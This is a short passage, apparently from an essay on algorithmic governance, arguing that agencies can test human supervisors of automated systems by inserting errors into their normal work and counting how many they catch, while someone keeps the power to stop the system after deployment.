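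Green's proposed review before deployment cannot find every shared fault, so somebody still needs the power to stop the system later. But the evidence he demands is more practical to get than proof that a fleet will never fail. An agency can insert errors into a supervisor's normal work and count how many the supervisor catches, which takes weeks rather than decades. If the supervisor catches almost none, the agency cannot use human review to justify adopting the algorithm.
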